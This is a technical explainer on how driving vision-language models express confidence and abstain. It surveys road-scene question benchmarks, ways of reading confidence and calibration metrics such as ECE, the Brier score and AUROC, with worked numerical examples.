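# Calibration and Abstention in Driving Vision-Language Models

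## Road-scene questions, confidence and abstention

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given images from a car's cameras, it can answer questions about the road, such as how many people are waiting at the crossing, whether a van at the curb is about to pull out, or which car has right of way. The term "driving VLM" covers both general-purpose models and models with extra training on traffic, as long as they answer such questions. Most published tests count how many answers a model gets right. Anyone who wants a vehicle to act on those answers also needs to know whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it declines to answer when the images don't show enough to answer the question.

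A model might be asked "Is the traffic light ahead red?" when the light is red and in plain view. It could correctly answer "yes", with 95% confidence or with only 55%. It could also wrongly answer "no" with 95% confidence, and a car that acted on that answer would drive into the junction. Answering "I cannot tell" would be useless here, but it would be correct if a truck blocked the camera's view of the light.

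Confidence has to be judged over many questions. A single wrong answer given at 80% confidence doesn't show that the confidence was inappropriate, since one in five such answers should be wrong. Three qualities matter across a set of questions: calibration, discrimination and abstention. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is high when right answers carry more confidence than wrong ones, and it depends only on the order of the confidences, not their level. Abstention means declining to answer. The model may pick a "cannot tell" option from a list or write as much unprompted, or the software around it may discard every answer whose confidence falls below a set threshold. Good abstention withholds answers that would have been guesses and keeps the rest.

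A model can be good at calibration, at ranking its answers by confidence, or at abstention while being bad at the other two. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions about traffic lights, a truck hides the light in ten. One model answers every question with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, and it never abstains. A second model gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. It ranks its answers perfectly, but its answers at 95% are never right, and an engineer who discarded every answer below 90% would discard none. A third model replies "I cannot tell" to exactly the ten questions with the hidden light, then answers the other 90 with 99% confidence and gets 30 wrong. It abstains well when evidence is missing, but its confidence is too high and is the same for right and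 wrong answers. Researchers therefore score calibration, ranking and abstention separately from each other and from accuracy.

### How a model produces an answer

The technical report *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from the Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a driving model of a common design. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, turns each picture into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside pieces of words. These tokens do not show which camera took the picture or when, so the developers add text labels for the direction of view and the time step. The language model processes the visual tokens and the question, then assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in the answer. It outputs one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

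When a model answers a yes/no question, the first token may determine the whole answer, so that token's probability, such as 0.9 for "yes", serves as the model's confidence. A confidence that the model writes out in words is a different quantity. In a longer reply, each token depends on the tokens before it, so a wrong early word affects the rest. Generation also always produces some text, and a model tends to write "I cannot tell" only where its training and the prompt have made that reply more probable than an answer.

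A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs driving actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes it as a VLM with an action head, a component that turns the model's internal representation into something a vehicle can execute. The output may be a series of points for the car to pass through, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. Some heads write the action as text tokens, some calculate the numbers directly, some score a set of candidate paths and pick one, and some start from random noise and refine it into a path.

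The model in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* belongs to the last group. Its planning module takes the VLM's internal states, the car's recent path and current motion, a navigation instruction and, if there is one, a written reason for the plan. It outputs 50 points that cover the next five seconds. Because a different computation produces this path, a probability of 0.95 on the words "the light is red" measures confidence only in that sentence. When an action head outputs text tokens, the action has its own token probabilities.

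A vehicle could use a VLM's text answers in several ways. In what Hu and colleagues call a dual-system design, a slow VLM supplies a decision or a reason in text, and a separate planner turns it into motion and can enforce physical and safety limits. Passengers might also ask the car questions, and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* argues for a single model that serves both the cockpit and the driving system on one computer. Misplaced confidence does far more harm when the planner relies on the answer than when the model is chatting with a passenger.

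### Kinds of question and forms of answer

The simplest questions ask what is in the scene. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *NuScenes-QA*, a large set of such questions, from nuScenes, a public collection of drives with camera images, laser-scanner data and 3D boxes around objects. They wrote 66 question templates, and a program filled them in and worked out each answer from the boxes. The questions ask whether something exists, how many there are, what an object is, what state it is in, and how two objects compare. Some need one step of spatial reasoning, such as finding the bus before identifying what is behind it.

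State questions can go into much finer detail. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, by Li, Tian and colleagues, presents VLADBench, a benchmark with 29 tasks. The tasks include identifying the type and status of a traffic light, a vehicle's brake lights or open doors, and the lane that a given light controls. The lane matters to the red-light question because a model may read the color correctly but apply it to the wrong lane.

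Distance questions require a measurement. To build *STRIDE-QA*, Ishihara, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) recorded drives in Tokyo with six cameras and a laser scanner, then used an automatic pipeline to compute where each object was and how it moved. The questions cover a marked object's distance, direction and speed. Some are about the same quantities one, two or three seconds ahead, so they require prediction. VLADBench also includes prediction questions, but they are less numerical, such as whether a pedestrian will cross or a car will cut in.

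*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) connects such questions into a graph that runs from perception (what is there) through prediction (what it may do) and planning (which actions are safe) to a driving behavior and a path. The paper's own model receives its earlier answers as context for later questions, so a mistake about the light can affect the driving decision. People annotated most of the part of the dataset that uses nuScenes images, and a rule-based program produced the part from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

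Other questions test knowledge of the rules of the road. *DRIVINGVQA* (Corbière, Roburin and colleagues, 2025) uses practice problems for the French driving theory test, keeping only those that nobody could answer without the picture. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar) bases its written questions on the official driver's handbooks of the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, and uses simulated images for questions on signs and right of way.

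The question closest to driving is what to do next. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks models for the best action in a scene and whether any other action would be safe. *WaymoQA* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also asks about the consequences of the action. In one example, the car has to cross the center line to get around a motorcycle at the roadside, then return before it meets an oncoming vehicle. Yu, Lee and colleagues chose their scenes from a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, with the help of a US government list of 47 situations that precede crashes.

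| Dataset | Source | Images | Size | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-QA | Qian and colleagues | 34,149 moments from nuScenes | 459,941 questions | One answer from a fixed set |
| DriveLM | Sima and colleagues | 4,871 frames from nuScenes, 64,285 from CARLA | About 443,000 and 1.6 million questions | Mostly text, with behavior classes and path points |
| DrivingVQA | Corbière and colleagues | Road photographs from French theory-test practice sites | 3,931 problems | Multiple choice, sometimes with several correct options |
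| STRIDE-QA | Ishihara and colleagues | 270,000 frames from 100 hours in Tokyo | 16 million questions | Numbers and short descriptions |
| WaymoQA | Yu and colleagues | Stills and video from eight cameras | 35,000 questions | Free text for training, four options for testing |

The meaning of a confidence score depends on the answer format. Blind guessing gets half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right but only a quarter of a four-option set, so 50% confidence is informative only for the four-option questions. Corbière and colleagues follow the French exam and count an answer as right only if it contains every correct option, so confidence in one option is not confidence in the whole answer. A numeric answer such as "twelve meters, 80% sure" can't be judged right or wrong until someone sets the allowed error. Ishihara and colleagues set limits for both distance and angle.

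Free text is the hardest to handle because a person or a program has to judge whether two differently worded sentences agree. Language models often do this, but they can favor long answers or answers in their own style, which is partly why Yu and colleagues chose multiple choice for their main test. Tang and colleagues combine the two formats by having the model write out its reasoning but scoring only its final choice.

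Few of these formats let a model answer "I cannot tell". In VLADBench, the standard prompt has the model select one answer from a list of four to ten. In a secondary free-text test, Yu and colleagues instruct the model to give the most likely answer if it is uncertain, and their scoring rules give a refusal none of the 20 points for clarity and relevance. These choices are sensible for a test of knowledge, but they mean that a model that abstained in the right places would score worse than one that guessed.

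Dataset makers also tried to remove questions without a good answer. Qian and colleagues dropped questions about objects that were absent from the scene. Sima and colleagues let annotators skip questions that did not fit a frame, and WaymoQA's checkers flagged ambiguous items for revision. WaymoQA has an Uncertainty category, with questions about blind spots and areas that could hide a danger, but each question has a correct option. Researchers can use such data to measure calibration and discrimination, and to detect a model that refuses too often. To test whether a model refuses when it should, they have to remove evidence from the images or write questions that cannot be answered from them.

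### Two reasons to be unsure

A model's confidence can be low either because the images lack the information needed to answer the question or because the model can't use the information they contain.

Yu and colleagues describe a lane change that looks feasible from the front camera but would end in a collision with a vehicle behind and to the side, which only the other cameras show. Even a highly capable model could not find that vehicle in the front view, so a model with only this view should decline to call the lane change safe. Evidence sufficiency is whether the images supplied contain what is needed to justify an answer, so it depends on both the question and the images. VLADBench includes traffic signals that are partly blocked at the end of a video but visible in earlier frames, so the whole clip is sufficient but the last frame alone is not.

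A model can also lack the skill to answer a question even when the image shows everything it needs. In one problem from Wei and colleagues, the picture shows three cars arriving at the same time at a junction without signs or lights. To answer, the model must know that drivers yield to traffic from the right and that going straight takes priority over turning left. If it doesn't know these rules, a handbook or further training would help, but another camera would not.

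In many real cases, uncertainty comes from both the image and the model. A distant traffic light may cover so few pixels that only a good model can read it. Predictions can also be uncertain because a person at the curb may not have decided whether to cross, which no image of the present can settle. The practical check is to show people the same images. Corbière and colleagues had six participants answer 240 of their questions under a time limit like that of the real exam. If competent drivers answer reliably, the images contain enough evidence and the doubt comes from the model. This works only if people see exactly what the model receives. In their free-text test, Yu and colleagues shrink each image to at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side, which may make a small red light unrecognizable.

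A confidence of 50% on the traffic light does not show whether the model lacks evidence or skill, and the two problems need very different remedies. If a truck is hiding the light, the car can use another camera or wait until the truck has moved, whereas developers can address a lack of skill by training the model or giving the task to another system. Better training should therefore reduce refusals about right of way, but not those about a hidden traffic light.

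## Ways to read a model's confidence

Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy requires a number for the confidence. Several methods can produce one, and they can give very different numbers for the same answer. Some need data from inside the model that a commercial provider may not release.

This section uses one example throughout, with invented numbers. A car's front camera shows a traffic light some way ahead, with the low sun behind it. The question is "What color is the traffic light ahead?", the possible answers are red, yellow and green, and the model answers "red".

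### Token probabilities

When a question has fixed options, a developer can read the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gives each option just before it outputs its choice. Suppose the prompt contains an image, a question and the options A for red, B for yellow and C for green. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.05 and "C" 0.15. The other 0.20 goes to tokens that are not options, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. The developer then renormalizes, dividing each option's probability by the total for all three, 0.80. This gives 0.75 for red, about 0.06 for yellow and about 0.19 for green. The method needs no extra model calls because the model already computes these probabilities when it answers.

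Renormalizing can hide how likely the model was to give an answer outside the three options. If each option had received only a tenth as much probability, red would still come out at 0.75, although the model was far more likely to write something else, perhaps that the sun hid the light. Recording the options' total probability before renormalizing shows when this happens. The reading also changes if the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Once it has written that the light looks red, it may give the letter A a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

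A free-text answer has one probability per token. If the model writes "The light is red" and the four words have probabilities of 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.75, their product is about 0.20 and their mean about 0.69. The product is the probability of that exact sentence, not the probability that the model would call the light red. The model could also have written "Red", "It is red" or "The signal is red". If those had probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, the four wordings would total 0.75, but the product would still be 0.20. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, warn that the product therefore underestimates a model's confidence. Longer answers lower it further, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1.

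The mean removes most of the effect of length, but it gives "The" and "is" the same weight as "red". A sentence with probabilities of 0.99 for each of the first three words and 0.50 for the color has a mean of 0.87, even though the model was unsure of the color, the only word that matters. Perplexity, a common variant, has the same weakness. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead and rises as confidence falls.

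Token probabilities can also be very high on plain errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) shows six questions that three VLMs all got wrong with more than 0.99 confidence, so a system that accepted every answer above 0.99 would have accepted these errors. They include denying visible objects and misreading colors. Zhang chose the six questions as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

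### Stated confidence

A developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence with its answer, for example as "95%", and use a program to extract the number. This usually takes one call and a few extra tokens, and it works on any model that returns text.

Researchers word the request for a model's confidence in different ways. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues use a standard prompt that tells the model to reason step by step, then give its answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% between fixed labels. In *VAUQ* (2026), Park, Oh and colleagues show the model its own answer in a second call and ask for a single number from 0 to 100. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead lists ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each assigned to a tenth of the probability scale.

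A program may fail to read a model's confidence if the model leaves the number out, writes "fairly sure", or gives 0.95 where the program expects 95. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of text-only language models, therefore checks separately whether a model gives a readable confidence and whether that confidence is right. Researchers who drop unreadable replies should report how many they dropped, because the questions that produced them may be unusually hard.

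A worse problem is that stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale. In the same audit, it averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token-probability confidence for the same questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that text models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Asking for a number seems to make overconfidence worse. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, compared with 14% when it could answer in words. The cause is unsettled, though *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests that training after pretraining may strengthen the tendency.

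Stated confidence can also change when someone asks again. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), Claude's repeated confidence ratings varied about six times as much on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of exam questions. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that VLMs' stated confidence depends little on the reasoning they have just written.

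Xuan and colleagues tested stated confidence in VLMs, with ten models in their main comparison. The questions covered college-level problems with images, educational videos, facts about things shown in pictures, and mathematics with diagrams. The models fell into three groups: instruction-tuned models, models with extra training to reason in text, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that can also work with images in their reasoning.

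The main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, where 0 is perfect. The second was AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives results for seven of the models on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with ten options each. The last column shows results when the question was part of the picture instead of the text prompt.

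| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE with the question in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasons with images | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.800 | 0.077 |
| o4-mini | Reasons with images | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.790 | 0.195 |
| o1 | Reasons in text | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.700 | 0.303 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | Reasons in text | 55.2% | 0.312 | 0.705 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.689 | 0.373 |
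| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.658 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.496 | 0.593 | 0.516 |

Accuracy doesn't explain all of these differences. The o1 model was only three points less accurate than o3, but its calibration error was five times as large. However, o3 was not well calibrated on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, where its ECE was 0.242 and its AUROC was only 0.586. Xuan and colleagues think that reasoning with images improves calibration, but they had only two models that do this, both closed models from OpenAI, so they could not rule out some other feature of OpenAI's training as the cause.

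The study also used IsoBench, a benchmark that presents the same mathematics, science, algorithm and chess problems as either images or text. Qwen2.5-VL 72B solved 54% of the image versions with an ECE of 0.431, and 78% of the text versions with an ECE of 0.200. A model's average stated confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. The sums here are 97% for images and 98% for text. So if the model was overconfident throughout, as most models in the study tended to be, its average confidence was almost the same for both formats, even though its accuracy was 24 points lower on images. A driving VLM that behaved like this would be about as confident when reading a traffic light it could barely see as when reading one it could see clearly.

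Different prompts helped only a little. In Top-K prompting, the model lists its three best guesses with a probability for each, and the program keeps the one with the highest confidence. The probabilities need not add up to 100%, so for the traffic light they could be red at 80%, green at 60% and yellow at 30%. In self-reflection, the model answers first and rates its answer in a second call. Xuan and colleagues' own method also uses two calls. In the first, the model describes the image and rates its confidence in that description. In the second, it answers the question and gives a final confidence. On the image versions of IsoBench, their method cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 0.431 to 0.365. Self-reflection lowered it to 0.402, and Top-K made it slightly worse, at 0.447.

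### Self-check

A self-check combines a second question with a token probability. Srinivasan and colleagues give the VLM the image, the original question and its answer, then ask, "Is the given answer correct for the question? Answer yes or no". They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and divide the first by the sum of the two. If the model gives "yes" 0.56 and "no" 0.24 for the answer "red", its confidence is 0.56 / 0.80, or 0.70. The check requires one extra call, which generates only one token.

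The self-check avoids the problem of competing wordings because it depends on the same two tokens whether the model first wrote "Red" or "The light is red". Srinivasan and colleagues compared the self-check with the product and the mean of token probabilities on 5,000 questions about everyday images. The self-check had the lowest calibration error for two of their three models, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, but the mean was better for the third, LLaVA-1.5. Developers therefore have to test the options on the model they are using. Even with the self-check, BLIP2's confidence was still too high without further correction.

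The check also uses the same model and image as the answer. If glare causes the vision encoder to represent a green light as red, the second call will probably repeat the mistake. A model may also tend to approve any answer it is given. Running the check on "green" and "yellow" as well is a simple test for this tendency. If "red" and "green" both get 0.70, the score is little evidence of the light's color.

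### Agreement among repeated answers

One measure of a model's confidence is how often its answers agree when it answers the same question several times. Each token is drawn at random according to its probability, so the answers can differ. If seven of ten answers about a traffic light mean red, two mean green and one means yellow, the agreement on red is 70%. A program first has to group free-text answers by meaning, so that "It's red" and "The signal is red" count as the same, and any grouping mistakes carry over into the confidence.

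Entropy takes account of how answers are spread across all the groups, while agreement measures only the share of the top answer. It is the negative sum of each group's share times the logarithm of that share. With natural logarithms, shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80. Ten answers that all meant red would give 0, and an even split among the three colors would give 1.10, so higher entropy means less confidence. When answers are grouped by meaning, the result is called semantic entropy. Without this grouping, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of 2.30 even if they all said the light was red.

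The main drawback of semantic entropy is that it is slow. On one data-center graphics processor, Park and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM, took 0.58 seconds per answer with stated confidence and 7.05 seconds with semantic entropy. VL-Uncertainty, a related method that also varies the image and the wording of the question without changing their meaning, took 13.6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 100 meters in 7 seconds. More hardware could produce the samples in parallel, but a car has limited computing power.

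How much sampling several answers improves the confidence estimate depends on the model. Park and colleagues tested four VLMs on four datasets and measured how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones. For three of the models, semantic entropy beat perplexity on every dataset. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did worse than perplexity on every dataset, with an AUROC between 51% and 60%, so agreement among that model's answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports that sampling methods did slightly better on some datasets than its own score, which uses token probabilities and visual information, but required much more computation.

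Repeated answers also can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If a model nearly always answers "red" when it can't make out a traffic light, ten samples will agree.

### Vision-aware scores

A model's confidence in an answer may depend little on the image. A model that has read many questions about traffic lights could favor "red" from the wording alone, and none of the methods so far would reliably detect this. Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with one image that fits common knowledge and others that contradict it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the entropy of the model's token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 83% on the ordinary images, but 48% on the contradictory ones, slightly worse than guessing.

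Their method, VAUQ, adds a measure of how much the image contributed:

1. The model answers the question as usual. At each token, the program calculates the entropy of the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, then averages it over the answer. This is the entropy term.
2. The program finds the image regions that the answer drew on most. It uses attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each part of its input when it produces a token. It adds up the weights from the answer's tokens to each patch of the image, across the middle and later layers of the network.
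3. It masks the patches with the highest totals, often between 30% and 60% of the image. In practice, it stops the model from attending to those patches and leaves the picture itself unchanged.
4. It calculates the entropy of the same answer again, now with the mask. The rise in entropy is the image-information term.
5. It multiplies that rise by a weight, α, and subtracts the result from the original entropy. A high final score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

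Suppose the model answers the traffic-light question with one token and can choose only among the three colors. It gives "red" a probability of 0.75 and the other two colors 0.19 and 0.06, for an entropy of about 0.70. If masking the area around the light raises the entropy to 1.05, close to an even split, the image-information term is 0.35 and, with α set to 1, the score is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. If the mask raises the entropy only to 0.75, the term is 0.05 and the score is 0.65. The token probability of "red" is the same in both cases, but in the second the model would have been almost as sure without seeing the light.

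On ViLP's contradictory images, the combined score reached an AUROC of 70% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 48% for entropy alone, and it did no worse on the ordinary ones. VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes by only a tenth of a point. It took 0.73 seconds per answer with LLaVA-1.5-7B, about a tenth of the time for semantic entropy, because it makes another pass over the existing answer instead of generating new ones.

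VAUQ has several limits for driving. Its score is not a probability and can even be negative, so a developer would have to convert the scores to probabilities before checking calibration. Park and colleagues tested only how well it ranks answers. The method needs no training, but they chose α and the mask size on held-out questions for each model and dataset, so a developer would want a set of road questions with known answers to do the same. They tested it on general images and describe a failure in which the attention weights missed relevant parts of a picture because it contained several prominent objects. The same failure could occur at a busy junction, where a distant traffic light is less prominent than many of the objects around it.

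Zhang uses a different vision-aware score. A separate object detector finds the object named in the question, the program blurs that area, and the score is how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A score near zero means the blur didn't affect the answer. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions scored this low. Zhang also tested the models' vision encoders on 83 of these questions. A simple classifier could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the most probable answer token changed only 2% to 11% of the time. Zhang concludes that the information reaches the encoder but often doesn't affect the answer.

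This is good evidence that something is lost between the encoder and the output, but a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the object. A blurred red light may still leave a red smudge, and a model that used the smudge would be right to keep its answer. The classifier shows that the encoder registers the blur, but it doesn't show whether the blur removed the information needed to answer the question. Zhang doesn't recommend replacing token probability with the blur score. Token probability was the best signal in 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the blur score alone was best in one, and combinations of signals were best in the other seven.

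### Which methods work on a closed model

Stated confidence and agreement among samples need only the text that a model returns, so they work through any interface that accepts images. Token probabilities and the self-check work only if the provider supplies the probabilities, and not all do. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for VLMs, could not apply methods that need them to the closed Gemini models for this reason. A researcher can approximate the self-check by asking the yes/no question many times and counting the answers, but that removes its speed advantage. VAUQ needs the most access because it reads and blocks attention inside the network, so outside the company that made the model, it is practical only when the weights can be downloaded.

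The restriction matters because stated confidence, the method that works on every model in a single call, is also one of the weakest. In Park and colleagues' tests, perplexity ranked answers better than stated confidence did in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. A carmaker that runs its own VLM on the car's computer can use any of these methods, but an outside tester of a closed model may have to choose between using a stated number and paying for repeated answers. A comparison of open and closed models is fair only if it uses the same method for both. If one model states 95% confidence and another's token probabilities give 75%, the two could still be right equally often.

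## Scoring confidence against correctness

Once every answer has a confidence, a tester compares that confidence with the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Published tests mostly use three scores. ECE measures calibration, AUROC measures discrimination, and the Brier score combines the two. The scores can rank two models differently, and road-scene questions have features that distort all three.

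### Two models and three scores

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Model B gives 0.95 to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.85 to the other 40, of which 16 are right.

To calculate ECE, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin:

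ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, accₖ is the fraction of those answers that are correct, and confₖ is their mean confidence. Model A's answers all fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Model B's ECE is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.85| = 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident model has points below it. Model A has a single point on the diagonal. Model B has one point slightly below it, at 0.95, and one far below it, at 0.85. ECE is the average vertical distance to the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers behind each point. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence,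 so a tester should also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence cᵢ and its outcome yᵢ:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives every answer at 0.7 confidence, so it scores (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. Model B gives 60 answers at 0.95, of which 54 are right, and 40 at 0.85, of which 16 are right. It scores (54 × 0.0025 + 6 × 0.9025 + 16 × 0.0225 + 24 × 0.7225) / 100 = 0.2325.

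For AUROC, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties count half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. All of model A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. For model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so model B's AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

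Model A has the better ECE and Brier score, but only model B's confidence can be used to identify errors. Discarding model B's answers with confidence below 0.90 would remove 24 of its 30 errors, along with 16 correct answers. Coverage, the share of questions answered, would fall to 60%, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers, would fall from 30% to 10%. No threshold helps with model A, because any threshold keeps either all of its answers or none.

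### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

Splitting the Brier score into two terms shows why model B scores worse despite its better ranking. If a group of answers all have confidence p and a share q of them are right, their mean squared difference is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second remains even when p equals q, and it is small only when nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong.

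*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) adds this up over all groups. With wₖ for the share of answers in group k and a for the overall accuracy, the result is:

Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum measures calibration and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The second sum measures discrimination. It grows as the groups' accuracies move away from the average, and because it is subtracted, a larger value lowers the score. The last term depends only on overall accuracy. For model B, the score is 0.0825 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.2325.

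*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gets the same split by scoring the answers with the original confidences, then with recalibrated ones, then with a single constant. For model B, recalibration means replacing 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.85 with 0.40, the accuracies of the two groups. The Brier score falls from 0.2325 to 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15, and the drop of 0.0825 measures the miscalibration. Stating the overall accuracy, 0.70, every time would score 0.21, so the ranking information lowers the score by 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06.

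| | Model A | Model B | Model B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.70 on all 100 | 0.95 on 60, 0.85 on 40 | 0.90 on 60, 0.40 on 40 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2325 | 0.15 |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.0825 | 0 |
| Discrimination part | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order. It can't help model A, whose confidence scores don't indicate which answers to move up or down. The 0.15 is optimistic, though, because the replacement values come from the same 100 answers used to calculate it. The result would probably be somewhat worse on new questions.

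The algebra also shows that a model can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If 70% of its answers in some group are right, the expected score is lowest when it states 0.70 for each of them. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. ECE is not strictly proper, because a developer who knew a model's average accuracy could attach that number to every answer and get an ECE near 0, as model A does. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it becomes infinite if a model states 100% for even one wrong answer, which makes it awkward for models that often state 100%.

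### The baseline for a Brier score

A model that always states its overall accuracy a as its confidence has a Brier score of a(1 − a). *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this value as the benchmark that a useful forecast should beat. The benchmark is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90% or 10%, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

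A Brier score can be misleading without a baseline. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) reports that DriveFusionQA-4B, a small driving VLM, scored 0.272 on DrivingVQA and 0.181 on questions from STRIDE-QA, where lower is better. Its accuracy was 50.4% on DrivingVQA and only 8.9% on STRIDE-QA, so a constant confidence equal to its accuracy would have scored 0.250 and 0.081. Compared with those baselines, the model was slightly worse on DrivingVQA and more than twice as bad on STRIDE-QA.

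In the same study, Mammen and colleagues computed AUROC from VAUQ, whose scores can't be used in ECE or the Brier score without conversion. An AUROC and an ECE in the same row of a table can therefore come from two different measures of confidence, and we can infer little about one measure from a low AUROC for the other.

### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on where the tester draws the bins, because underconfidence and overconfidence can cancel within a wide bin. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.72 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.78 to another 50, of which 30 are right. A bin from 0.7 to 0.8 holds all of them, with a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 75%, so ECE is 0. With bins half as wide, the two groups fall into separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.18 in each, and ECE is 0.18.

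Narrow bins instead overstate calibration error, because few answers fall into each one. If a perfectly calibrated model states 0.70 on ten questions, it will often get six or eight right. The gap between its accuracy and its confidence averages 0.11 by chance, falling to about 0.04 with 100 answers and 0.01 with 1,000. Since ECE uses absolute values, these gaps add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins each time. ECE was consistently large even though the true error was zero.

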